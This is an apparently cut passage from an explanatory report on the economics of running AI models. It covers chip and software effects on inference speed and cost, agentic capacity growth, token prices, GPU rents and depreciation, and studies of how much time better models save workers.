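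Agents can avoid much of this cost. They repeatedly send the same growing conversation to the model, and a provider that keeps the cache from the previous turn needs to process only the new part. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested chips on programming sessions in which more than 95% of the prompt tokens could come from the cache. Epoch AI's estimate treats every request as new, so the last row of the table overstates the cost of such work. Reusing a cache also means the chips do less arithmetic but rely more on memory, since they must store the old tokens and read them again for each new one.

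### What each hardware change does

Higher memory bandwidth speeds up decoding and lowers its cost when reading from memory is the limit. A GB200 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth, so in the single-chip example it would raise the top speed from 48 to about 114 tokens per second. The extra bandwidth doesn't help with a large batch that is already limited by arithmetic.

Using fewer bits per number helps both stages. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit parameters halves the data the chip reads in each step, which would double the top speed again, to about 229 tokens per second. Prefill also speeds up on a chip with 4-bit arithmetic. The smaller parameters free memory for more users' caches.

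Extra memory can increase the space for caches by a much larger percentage than it increases total memory, because the model's parameters take up a fixed amount. Quilici and colleagues compared eight-GPU servers with B200 and B300 chips on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The B300 has 50% more memory, but its server could hold caches for 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million on the B200 server. At 4 bits each, the parameters would occupy about 0.8 terabytes on either server. The B200 server has 1.5 terabytes in total and the B300 server has 2.3, so the B300 server would have about twice as much free space. With 384 agent sessions running at once, the B300 server found 91% of the tokens it needed in its fast memory. With only 196 sessions, the B200 server found 73% in fast memory and had to fetch nearly 20% from slower memory.

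Larger groups of linked chips let one copy of the parameters serve more users. Suppose 870 people use Kimi K2.6 on 72 GB200s. If the chips form one rack, they read the parameters together in 0.87 milliseconds. If they are split into nine servers of eight, each server serves about 97 users and needs its own copy, which it takes 7.8 milliseconds to read. Epoch AI's formula gives the single rack about six times the output of the nine servers. The servers could match the rack's output if each took on nine times as many users, but each user would get a ninth of the rack's speed.

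Benchmarks with loose speed requirements therefore show little benefit from the larger group of chips. In NVIDIA's results for DeepSeek-R1, the 72-chip GB200 rack produced about 6,750 tokens per second per chip, while an eight-chip B200 server produced 7,320. For gpt-oss 120B, a smaller model from OpenAI, the rack was ahead by 5%.

Adding chips eventually makes a model slower, because the chips must exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 16-bit numbers runs fastest on about 26 H100s. Each user then gets about 236 tokens per second, or one every 4.2 milliseconds, at 2.6 times the lowest possible cost per token. If bandwidth rose to Rubin's level, 5.7 times the H100's, but communication delays stayed the same, the top speed would only double.

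Erdil compared a version of the model with commercial prices from 2024. The fastest service using Nvidia chips delivered about 150 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B at 90 cents per million tokens. Its speed was within a factor of two of the predicted maximum, and its price was within a factor of two of the cost of renting the chips.

### What software adds

Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the chips must read the large model. A small draft model proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the tokens that match its own predictions and discards the rest. According to Epoch AI, the best versions triple decode output at a fixed batch size. The gain for whole requests is 1.6 to 2 times, because the method doesn't speed up prefill. The method relies on idle arithmetic units, so it stops helping once the batch is large enough to keep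 them busy.

Providers can also run the two stages on separate machines. One group of chips processes prompts and sends the finished caches to a second group, which writes the answers. Each group can then use the batch size and division of work that suit its stage, and a long new prompt doesn't interrupt other users' answers. The fastest Nvidia systems that Quilici and colleagues tested on DeepSeek V4 Pro worked this way. On AMD's MI355X, the same approach barely increased output at best and greatly delayed the first token of each answer.

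Software for a new chip can improve quickly. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports that updates to one Nvidia program raised the GB200's output by up to five times in four months for work that needs fast responses. Updates can also change which chip offers the best performance per dollar. The MI355X roughly matched the B200 on this measure when running DeepSeek V4 Pro until 21 August 2026, when new optimizations put the B200 ahead.

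Programmers often don't tune software for older chips. Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper chips performed poorly on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, partly because programmers had not tuned the chips' software for the model. Comparisons between generations therefore reflect differences in software tuning as well as hardware.

### Measurements across generations

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark, and repeats its tests whenever the software or hardware changes. *About InferenceX* defines interactivity as the number of tokens per second that each user receives once the answer begins. On any system, a larger batch size raises total output but lowers interactivity, so the benchmark produces a curve for each chip rather than a single score. Two chips can be compared fairly only at the same interactivity.

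*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Blackwell with Hopper and with AMD's chips. According to a summary on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, Blackwell racks produced between 9.7 and 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, depending on response speed. At high response speeds, they had up to about 100 times the output of a well-tuned H100 system.

Even the low end of that range is four times the 2.4-fold gain in the Kimi example. In that example, both chips have the same losses and store the parameters as 4-bit numbers. The H100 system in the benchmark used 8-bit numbers. In that format, DeepSeek R1's 670 billion parameters don't fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory in an eight-H100 server, so several servers must share the model over slower links. Differences in software probably explain some of the rest of the gap.

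The ratio grows with speed because the older system approaches its limit first. To answer faster, it must serve fewer users at once, and near its top speed it produces very little in total. A chip with even a slightly higher top speed can appear dozens of times better. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is an extreme example. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times the output per kilowatt of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks. At the GB300's fastest settings, the claimed advantage was between 8.6 and 104 times. In most of these tests, neither chip used the feature that predicts several tokens at once, which Nvidia systems commonly use in practice. With it switched on for the GB300, Jalapeño's peak efficiency lead was about 1.5 times.

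Nvidia's advertised figures come from conditions that favour its newer chips. Eassa's *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x* reports a cost per token up to 35 times lower on GB300 racks than on Hopper. IT-Online notes that the largest savings occur when responses must be fast. The advantage over the previous Blackwell chip, the GB200, is far smaller. With prompts of 128,000 tokens and answers of 8,000, the GB300's cost per token is up to 1.5 times lower. In NVIDIA's DeepSeek-R1 results, the GB300 produced 28% more output per chip, but it costs about 24% more per hour.

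Tests with agents give ratios between these extremes. AgentX, the newer part of InferenceX, replays recorded programming sessions, including their pauses and the additional agents they launch. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro tests, the median prompt was 88,000 tokens and the median answer was 413. On another model, Qwen3.5 397B, Quilici and colleagues measured 12 times as much performance per dollar on the B300 as on the H100. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while meeting targets for speed and the delay before the first token. NVIDIA reports that, at one of these targets, GB300 racks served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200.

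Newer hardware doesn't always make a model cheaper to run. The H200 was competitive with the B200 in performance per dollar when only a few DeepSeek V4 Pro sessions were running, but it fell behind as more sessions filled its memory. On MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion parameters, ordinary eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers were cheaper per token than the racks. The software that assigns requests to chips had become a bottleneck on the racks, and programmers had not yet adapted the model to run across many chips.

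### The world's capacity to run agents

Since the ratio between chips varies so much, Epoch AI built the Inference Performance Index for one demanding kind of work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. The GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200, although its peak 8-bit rate is only about 2.5 times as high.

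In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold and found that agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Blackwell accounts for most of the difference between this and the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power. By mid-2026, it supplied about 73% of the world's agentic capacity but only half of its 8-bit computing power. Google's TPUv7 supplied about 14% of the agentic capacity.

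The index measures what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. The same proportional shortfall on every chip would not change the growth estimate, but the estimate would be too high if the newest chips, whose software is less mature, fell short by more.

Epoch AI expects growth in total agentic capacity to slow. The total has been growing 4.6 times a year, but the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it. The earlier estimate based on Kimi K2.6 implied growth of 3.4 times a year.

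On the index, Rubin will be a smaller improvement than Blackwell was, with about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per GPU. But NVIDIA advertises token costs up to 35 times lower than the GB300's for programming agents. For providers that can accept slower responses, the index is probably the better guide to how much more work each Rubin GPU will do.

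## Prices of tokens and chip time, and how long a chip is worth running

The price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year, much faster than chips have improved. Many customers' bills have still risen, and in 2026 the rent on AI chips rose too, even for designs four to six years old. Higher rents keep old chips profitable for longer, which affects when owners replace them and how they should account for their cost.

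### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it costs to run a whole benchmark. They collected token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, using the cheapest provider of each model between April 2024 and October 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI tested it. For each benchmark, they then fitted the formula

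log(price) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × logit(score) + β<sub>2</sub> × time

The logit of a score, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), turns the usual S-shaped relation between compute and scores into a straight line. The coefficient β<sub>2</sub> gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The main sample leaves out any model that was worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a cost-conscious buyer would not choose it.

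The table shows the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

| Benchmark | Type of task | All models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) |
| Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – |

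At the GPQA-Diamond rate, a result that costs $100 today would cost $19 in a year and $3.50 in two. The evidence for software is weak. It comes from only 13 price observations, and its interval includes no fall in prices.

Epoch AI found a much wider range, estimating that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, on GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The first model to reach a high score is often large and expensive, so later models can be much cheaper. Developers can, for example, train a small model on a large one's answers or switch to a mixture of experts.

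Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their overall figures are lower than Epoch AI's. They counted the tokens each model used, while Epoch AI compared prices per token. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model writes five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves. Their data also start in 2024, after the market's first year, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Converting a short drop into a yearly rate can widen the gap, because a thirtyfold fall in six months becomes 900-fold a year. For someone budgeting for a task, Gundlach and colleagues' five- to tenfold figure is the better guide because it includes the extra tokens.

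### Hardware, methods and competition

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the effect of technical progress on prices from the effect of changing profit margins. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open-weight ones, shrinking margins probably explain part of the difference.

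They then divided the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware. They assumed that the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.43. The remainder is their estimate of algorithmic progress:

- GPQA-Diamond: 5.3 ≈ 1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms)
- Mock AIME: 11.7 ≈ 2.5 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms)

Algorithms account for most of the fall on the science questions and about half on the mathematics.

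The threefold figure probably includes some hardware gains. A provider's costs depend on chip rents, which fell during much of this period as supply caught up with demand. New chips have also improved inference more than their peak computing rates suggest. If hardware costs really halved each year, the algorithmic factor would be 2.3 instead of 3.2. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Among all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, too little to distinguish from no change.

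### Why bills can still rise

The cost of a task is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, and both have risen for the most capable models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on a typical new model stayed flat or increased. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified rose by about 10% a year, and some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Developers had built larger models that reason for longer, which offset the savings from efficiency gains and sometimes outweighed them.

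List prices for leading models fell at first. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o cost between a quarter and a sixth as much as GPT-4. Prices at the top of the market have since risen. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, costs about $30 per million output tokens, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50, according to the venture investor Tunguz.

Agents use far more tokens. A 500-token answer from a model that charges $10 per million tokens costs half a cent. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens at $50 per million costs $10, or 2,000 times as much. If the price of a fixed level of performance fell sevenfold a year, the agent's task would take almost four years to fall to half a cent.

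Heavy users have responded to better models by spending more. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent output a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. The 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. These figures use list prices, so OpenAI's own costs are lower. Outside customers do pay such prices. SemiAnalysis's spending on Anthropic's models has reached an annual rate of $10.95 million. *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, by the investment firm Galaxy, describes users who switch to cheaper open models and spend the savings on more tokens.

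### Token use and the capacity to serve it

Token use appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce tokens. In the estimate based on Kimi K2.6, capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI compares this with the number of tokens processed, which was growing about tenfold a year both at Google and, in an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View, across all providers. At those rates, the ratio of use to capacity rises about 2.9-fold each year.

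Exponential View's worldwide total was about 5 billion tokens per second, probably including prompts. If every request had 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 output tokens, about 560 million of these would be output tokens. That is less than 3% of the 20 billion per second that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, use would be about 8% of the chips' capacity. If the growth rates continued, use would reach these chips' capacity in another 2.4 to 3.3 years.

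Chips became scarce much sooner than that. Developers need many of them for training and experiments, and their best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. Providers also need spare capacity for busy hours, and token counts leave out most of the compute used for images and video.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens programmers might use. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day after subtracting prompts. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips could produce 500 million per second with the longest prompts. But programmers at large technology companies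 have unusually generous budgets, so the upper figure describes possible demand rather than actual use.

Growth in tokens is a poor measure of growth in demand for chips, because tokens from small models and cached prompts take less computation than others. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, was handling 125 times as many tokens in 2026 as in January 2025, according to Galaxy. Over the same period, open models' share of its traffic rose from 27% to 75%. Part of the growth may therefore have come from customers switching to OpenRouter from providers' own services or choosing cheaper models.

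Demand still appears to be ahead of supply in late 2026. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, less than half the rate at which tokens had been growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has been doubling about every month. According to Tunguz, the chief executives of Alphabet and Amazon described a shortage of capacity in the second quarter, and Amazon's chief executive expected it to last through 2027.

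### Chip rents from 2023 to 2026

Rents are more direct evidence of scarcity than token counts because they show what customers will pay for the same chip at different times. The H100 was expensive to rent when it was new, but rents fell as Nvidia shipped more chips and new cloud companies competed for customers. Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* put the decline at 64% by December 2025.

GPU rents then rose, although most observers had expected them to keep falling once Blackwell arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year contracts, which are more representative than advertised prices because customers rent most chips for six months or longer. The price of an H100 on these contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some extended their contracts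 through 2028. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that GPU rents had risen about 30% that year and identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the likely cause.

Limited supply was another reason. Memory prices rose several-fold, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. As a result, some cloud companies postponed or cancelled new data centres, which left fewer chips to rent. AI developers also renewed the contracts on their old H100s, so those chips didn't return to the market.

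Rents rose further in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz published that autumn. Rents had gone up 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 since January. Even the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

Advertised prices vary too much to give a single market rate. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median price of an H100 in November 2026 was $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved. For a B300, the medians were $9.32 on demand and $5.02 reserved. An H200 cost from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, depending on the provider. Providers listed the B300 as available in only 10% of their offers and the H100 in 30%, although many offers gave no stock information.

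### When an old chip is worth running

A chip is worth running as long as its output sells for more than the cost of its power, space and upkeep. Once the chip is bought, its purchase price doesn't affect this decision, because the owner can't recover the money by switching the chip off. In October 2025, H100 rents were close to $1.65 an hour, the level at which Introl calculated that providers could no longer recover their investment. Buying a new H100 to rent out might have been a mistake, but owners still had good reason to keep running the ones they had.

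Better chips reduce the value of old ones by doing the same work for less. If customers can choose freely between the two, an hour on an H100 is worth

price of a GB300-hour ÷ number of H100s that one GB300 replaces

At $2.31 an hour, a GB300 just covers a large cloud company's full cost of buying and running it, which might happen if supply were plentiful. At $5.02 an hour, the median price for a reserved B300 (the same GPU without Nvidia's CPU), it earns a large profit because chips are scarce. We assume that an H100 costs $0.40 an hour to run.

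The number of H100s that a GB300 replaces depends on the work. In Nvidia's tests with Llama 3.1 405B, the GB300 trained 3.2 times as fast as the H100. On Epoch AI's index, it has eight times the H200's capacity for running agents. In a test reported by Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, each GB300 served 57.5 agents and each H200 served 1.4, a ratio of 41. The H100 has less memory than the H200, so it would probably do slightly worse in the last two comparisons.

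| Type of work | H100s replaced by one GB300 | Value of an H100-hour, plentiful supply | Value of an H100-hour, shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3.2 | $0.72 | $1.57 |
| Running agents, Epoch AI's index | 8 | $0.29 | $0.63 |
| Running agents, Nvidia's test | 41 | $0.06 | $0.12 |

With ample power, the H100 is worth running whenever its value exceeds $0.40. It can still earn money from training in both cases. On Epoch AI's index, it is worth using for agents only during a shortage, and at the speeds in Nvidia's test it is never worth using for them. An old chip can therefore stop being worth using for one kind of work years before its owner has a reason to switch it off.

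When supply is plentiful, the H100 stops being worth running for training once a chip that costs $2.31 an hour does 5.8 times as much work (2.31 ÷ 0.40). That chip would have to be 1.8 times as fast as the GB300 at the same cost. The next generation could achieve this, but only if its price didn't rise in proportion to its speed.

Scarce power adds another cost, because an old chip takes up electricity that a new one could use. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 2.08 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the equipment. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts on the same basis, removing one frees enough power for 0.67 of a GB300. The owner should keep the H100 only if

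H100 value − $0.40 > 0.67 × (GB300 price − $2.31)

At the shortage price, the right-hand side is $1.82, so the H100 must earn at least $2.22 an hour. Training earns only $1.57, so the owner should replace the chip even though it still makes a profit. At the plentiful-supply price, the right-hand side is zero, so replacing the chip brings no extra profit and the H100 can keep training. A shortage of chips raises what an H100 earns, but where power is also limited, it raises the value of the H100's electricity by more. The owner could then sell the H100 or move it to a site with spare power.

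At actual rents in November 2026, an H100 was still worth keeping. Its reserved price of $3.26 was well above the $2.22 threshold. Customers were paying about two-thirds as much for an H100 as for a B300, although the B300 does at least three times as much work in these comparisons. Many couldn't get a newer chip, and others had software or small jobs that gained little from one. If Blackwell chips became easy to rent, the H100's price would probably move closer to the values in the table.

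### How long chips last in company accounts

Companies don't record the full price of a chip as a cost in the year they buy it. They spread it over the years in which they expect to use the chip, usually in equal parts, a method called straight-line depreciation:

yearly depreciation = purchase price ÷ assumed life

An H100 that cost $26,000 adds $4,333 a year to costs over six years, or $6,500 over four. For $100 billion of chips, the figures are as follows:

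| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation | Extra cost if the life is two years shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $16.7 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 5 years | $20.0 billion | $13.3 billion |

The assumed life of a chip doesn't change its total cost or directly affect cash. If purchases were constant for many years, it wouldn't affect yearly profits either, because a company that assumed longer lives would depreciate each chip more slowly but have more chips to depreciate at once. It affects profits now because purchases are growing fast. A company that increased its purchases by 70% a year until they reached $100 billion would report about $39 billion of depreciation that year with six-year lives and $53 billion with four-year lives.

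At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster. Alphabet and Microsoft were using six years.

Critics think these depreciation periods are too long for AI chips. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years was more realistic, and that the largest companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Depreciation* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog, compares AI chips with Bitcoin mining machines, which miners depreciated over five years. An earlier post on the blog had put the machines' economic life at only 16 months, because more efficient ones arrived so quickly.

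The comparison with Bitcoin is imperfect because demand for AI computing can grow when it becomes cheaper, and an H100 that is too slow for agents can do other work. The Bitcoin network pays out a fixed number of new coins however much computing power miners add, so a better machine takes income directly from older ones. Nvidia similarly told the critics that customers' depreciation schedules of four to six years matched how long they used its chips, and that A100s from 2020 were still busy.

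So far, the rental market has supported the longer lives. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for several GPUs were 9% to 143% higher than if they had fallen in a straight line to zero over six years, Asianet Newsable reports. Under the H100 contracts that run through 2028, some chips installed in 2023 will still have paying customers after five years. Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in the industry as an investor, and SemiAnalysis has one as a broker between AI developers and cloud companies, but Sarı's independent index also shows high prices for old chips.

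High rents during a shortage don't show how long chips will stay profitable once supply catches up. A year before these figures, H100 rents had been falling for most of the chip's life. If a chip on a six-year depreciation schedule stops earning money after four years, a third of its price is still on the books, and the owner has to record that amount as a loss at once. The loss would be about $8,700 for an H100 bought at $26,000. Newer chips carry a greater risk because companies have bought far more of them and would probably have to write them down at the same time if demand fell or a much better generation arrived.

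## How much time better models save workers

Better models save workers time, but the savings have grown much more slowly than the models' abilities. In the most direct experiment so far, a year of model progress cut the time workers needed for professional tasks by about 8%, while the length of task that AI agents could complete on their own was doubling every few months. The gains in software are larger, but much of the extra code doesn't lead to more products.

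### Translators and training compute

Most studies of AI at work compare people who have a particular tool with people who don't, so they can't show how much a better model would add. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) measured this by giving 300 professional translators models trained with different amounts of compute. Each task was to translate a short English passage into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator did one task without AI, then five more either with one of 13 randomly assigned models or in a control group without AI, for a total of 1,800 tasks. Three experienced translators graded each translation on a seven-point scale, and an average grade of 6 or more earned a $2 bonus.

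Access to any model cut the average time by 31%, from 601 to 414 seconds. Among translators with a model, each tenfold increase in training compute saved 51 seconds, or 12.3% of the 414-second average. Merali also ran the regression on the logarithm of time, which measures proportional savings and gives less weight to unusually slow translators, and found a saving of about 9%. Quality also improved by 0.25 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

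Slower translators saved more time. Merali split translators by their speed on the first task and found that ten times the compute saved the slower half 21.1% of their time (about 90 seconds) and the faster half 4.9% (about 21 seconds). Both percentages appear to use the same average time of about 425 seconds. The slower half presumably took longer than that, so the proportional gap is probably smaller.

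### Longer tasks in consulting, analysis and management

A second paper by Merali, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), reports a similar experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from Prolific, an online panel, and the screening rejected about 90% of applicants. They did tasks such as analysing a website test, choosing a steel supplier or correcting a report on investment in Greece. Each task paid $15, or $30 if graders gave the result at least 5 out of 7.

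The table compares the two experiments. The time savings come from the regressions on the logarithm of time, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without AI | 10.0 minutes | 26.7 minutes |
| Average time with any model | 6.9 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| Time saved by ten times the compute | 9% | 5.9% |
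| 95% interval | 2% to 15% saved | 16% saved to 6% lost |
| Change in grade with ten times the compute | +0.25 points | about zero |

In the second experiment, people with AI took 6% less time on average, a difference small enough to be chance. Their earnings per minute, before bonuses, averaged 50% more than the control group's plain average of $0.98. Merali's headline figure is an 81% increase, from $0.69 to $1.24, but it uses the control group's level on one reference task as the baseline.

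The 50% can be consistent with a 6% fall in time because a few very fast workers can greatly raise average earnings per minute while most people save little time. If two people each take 30 minutes over a $15 task, they both earn 50 cents a minute. If one then finishes in 5 minutes and the other in 50, they earn $3.00 and $0.30 a minute. Their average time has fallen by only 8%, but their average earnings per minute have more than tripled.

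AI did raise quality, by 0.6 points on the seven-point scale.

### How the yearly gain splits between compute and methods

Merali compared task times with the models' release dates. Task time fell by about 8% for each year later that a model was released, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 15%. This corresponds to a drop of 0.0069 per month in the logarithm of task time.

In a separate regression, ten times the training compute lowered the logarithm of task time by 0.0608, a time saving of 5.9% (e<sup>−0.0608</sup> ≈ 0.941). The paper's introduction gives 6.3%, which is the corresponding increase in speed (e<sup>0.0608</sup> ≈ 1.063) rather than the time saved.

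Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year over the period. The share of the yearly gain that comes from compute is therefore

(0.0608 × log<sub>10</sub> 6.1) ÷ (0.0069 × 12) ≈ 0.048 ÷ 0.083 ≈ 58%

Merali attributes the rest to better algorithms and anything else that improved over time. This 58–42 split is from the paper's discussion, but the abstract gives 56–44.

Both estimates of the split are much less certain than they look. The interval for the compute effect includes zero, so compute could account for all of the yearly gain or none of it. The compute regression includes only people with a model, while the release-date regression also includes the control group, as if its members had used a model from November 2022, so part of the 8% reflects the benefit of having AI at all. Newer models also usually have both more compute and better methods, so the compute effect probably includes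 some of the gain from methods.

If the result is correct, more training compute saves workers only a little time on each task. If training compute grows fivefold a year, compute alone saves 4.2% of task time a year, or about a minute on a 26-minute task. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of a language model's error by about a third but a worker's time by only 6%. Workers spend much of that time reading the task, deciding what to ask and checking the answer, and a better model doesn't necessarily make those steps faster.

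### Tasks that need other software

AI helped much less when the work involved spreadsheets, email or long documents. It raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical and writing tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks that needed tools, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Much of this gap probably arose because participants used the models through a text chat with limited access to tools. A manager who needed a project timeline could ask the model for advice but still had to build the timeline in a spreadsheet. Agents that can open files and use other programs might save far more time on the same task.

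It is less clear whether newer models improved more slowly on tasks with tools than on analytical tasks. Merali estimates that each year of model progress reduced the time taken by 10.7% on analytical tasks and 4.8% on tasks with tools. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds and experience with AI changes these estimates to about 10.5% and 9.6%, but the estimate for tasks with tools is still too imprecise to rule out no improvement.

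### Why stronger models didn't improve the finished work

On the analytical tasks, Merali also had graders score answers that the models produced on their own. Their scores rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they used.

Participants improved the answers of weak models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 on their own, but made the strongest models' answers worse. Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop when they reach it, or that they can improve an answer only if it isn't much better than what they could write themselves, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

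The bonus makes the first explanation less convincing. Participants with a top model could have earned it more often by submitting the model's answer unchanged, so their edits probably cost them money. They may not have recognised how good the answer was. They may also have given the model less of the task description than Merali did, and so started from a worse answer.

Translators did produce better work with larger models. They were using one skill they practised every day, which may have made it easier for them to judge a translation than for an analyst to judge an unfamiliar business plan. If so, workers' ability to judge AI output is an important limit on what they gain from better models.

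Participants in both experiments did short, self-contained tasks, with no colleagues to consult and no existing work to fit in with, so Merali's results can't show how much time a team saves on a project that lasts weeks. Merali's estimate that model progress could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years also depends on these tasks.

### A company that set out to double its output

The best evidence on longer work comes from software developers, who now use agents that can edit and test code on their own. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which colleagues normally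 review before merging them into the shared code.

The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that, by April 2026, AI had multiplied output by 1.46.

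The estimate depends on the method. The estimated gain is 22% when averaged over all the months after adoption, a period in which developers used AI less than in April 2026. Two other methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, give 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

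The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and pull requests that added new features increased faster than pull requests overall, so developers didn't reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company was unusually favourable for AI, though, because it had no limits on tool spending and many new code repositories. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

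Differences of this kind may explain why earlier trials disagreed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers and found that an early tool, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. A 2025 METR trial found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. Those developers worked on mature projects, the kind where the company's developers gained least.

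The cost of the tools rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went from $42 to $856 per developer. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19. That is still cheap compared with an engineer's time, but the company was paying for many more tokens for each additional change.

### Better models or more practice

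Developers at the company produced 1.5 times as much after three months with AI and twice as much after nine. During that time, the developers gained practice and the models improved. He and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking for jumps in output after major model releases. But they found an equally large jump at a made-up release date in August 2025, so the method couldn't identify the effect of a new model.

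*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) has better evidence that the models mattered. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the tool's effect on output fell at first, held steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If practice were the main cause, the rise would probably have been more gradual. Early users of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool whose underlying model stayed the same during the months studied, showed no later rise.

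The comparison isn't conclusive, because people may need longer to learn an agent than an autocomplete tool. It still suggests that better models raise the output of people who already use AI, but it doesn't measure how much of that increase comes from training compute.

### From written code to released software

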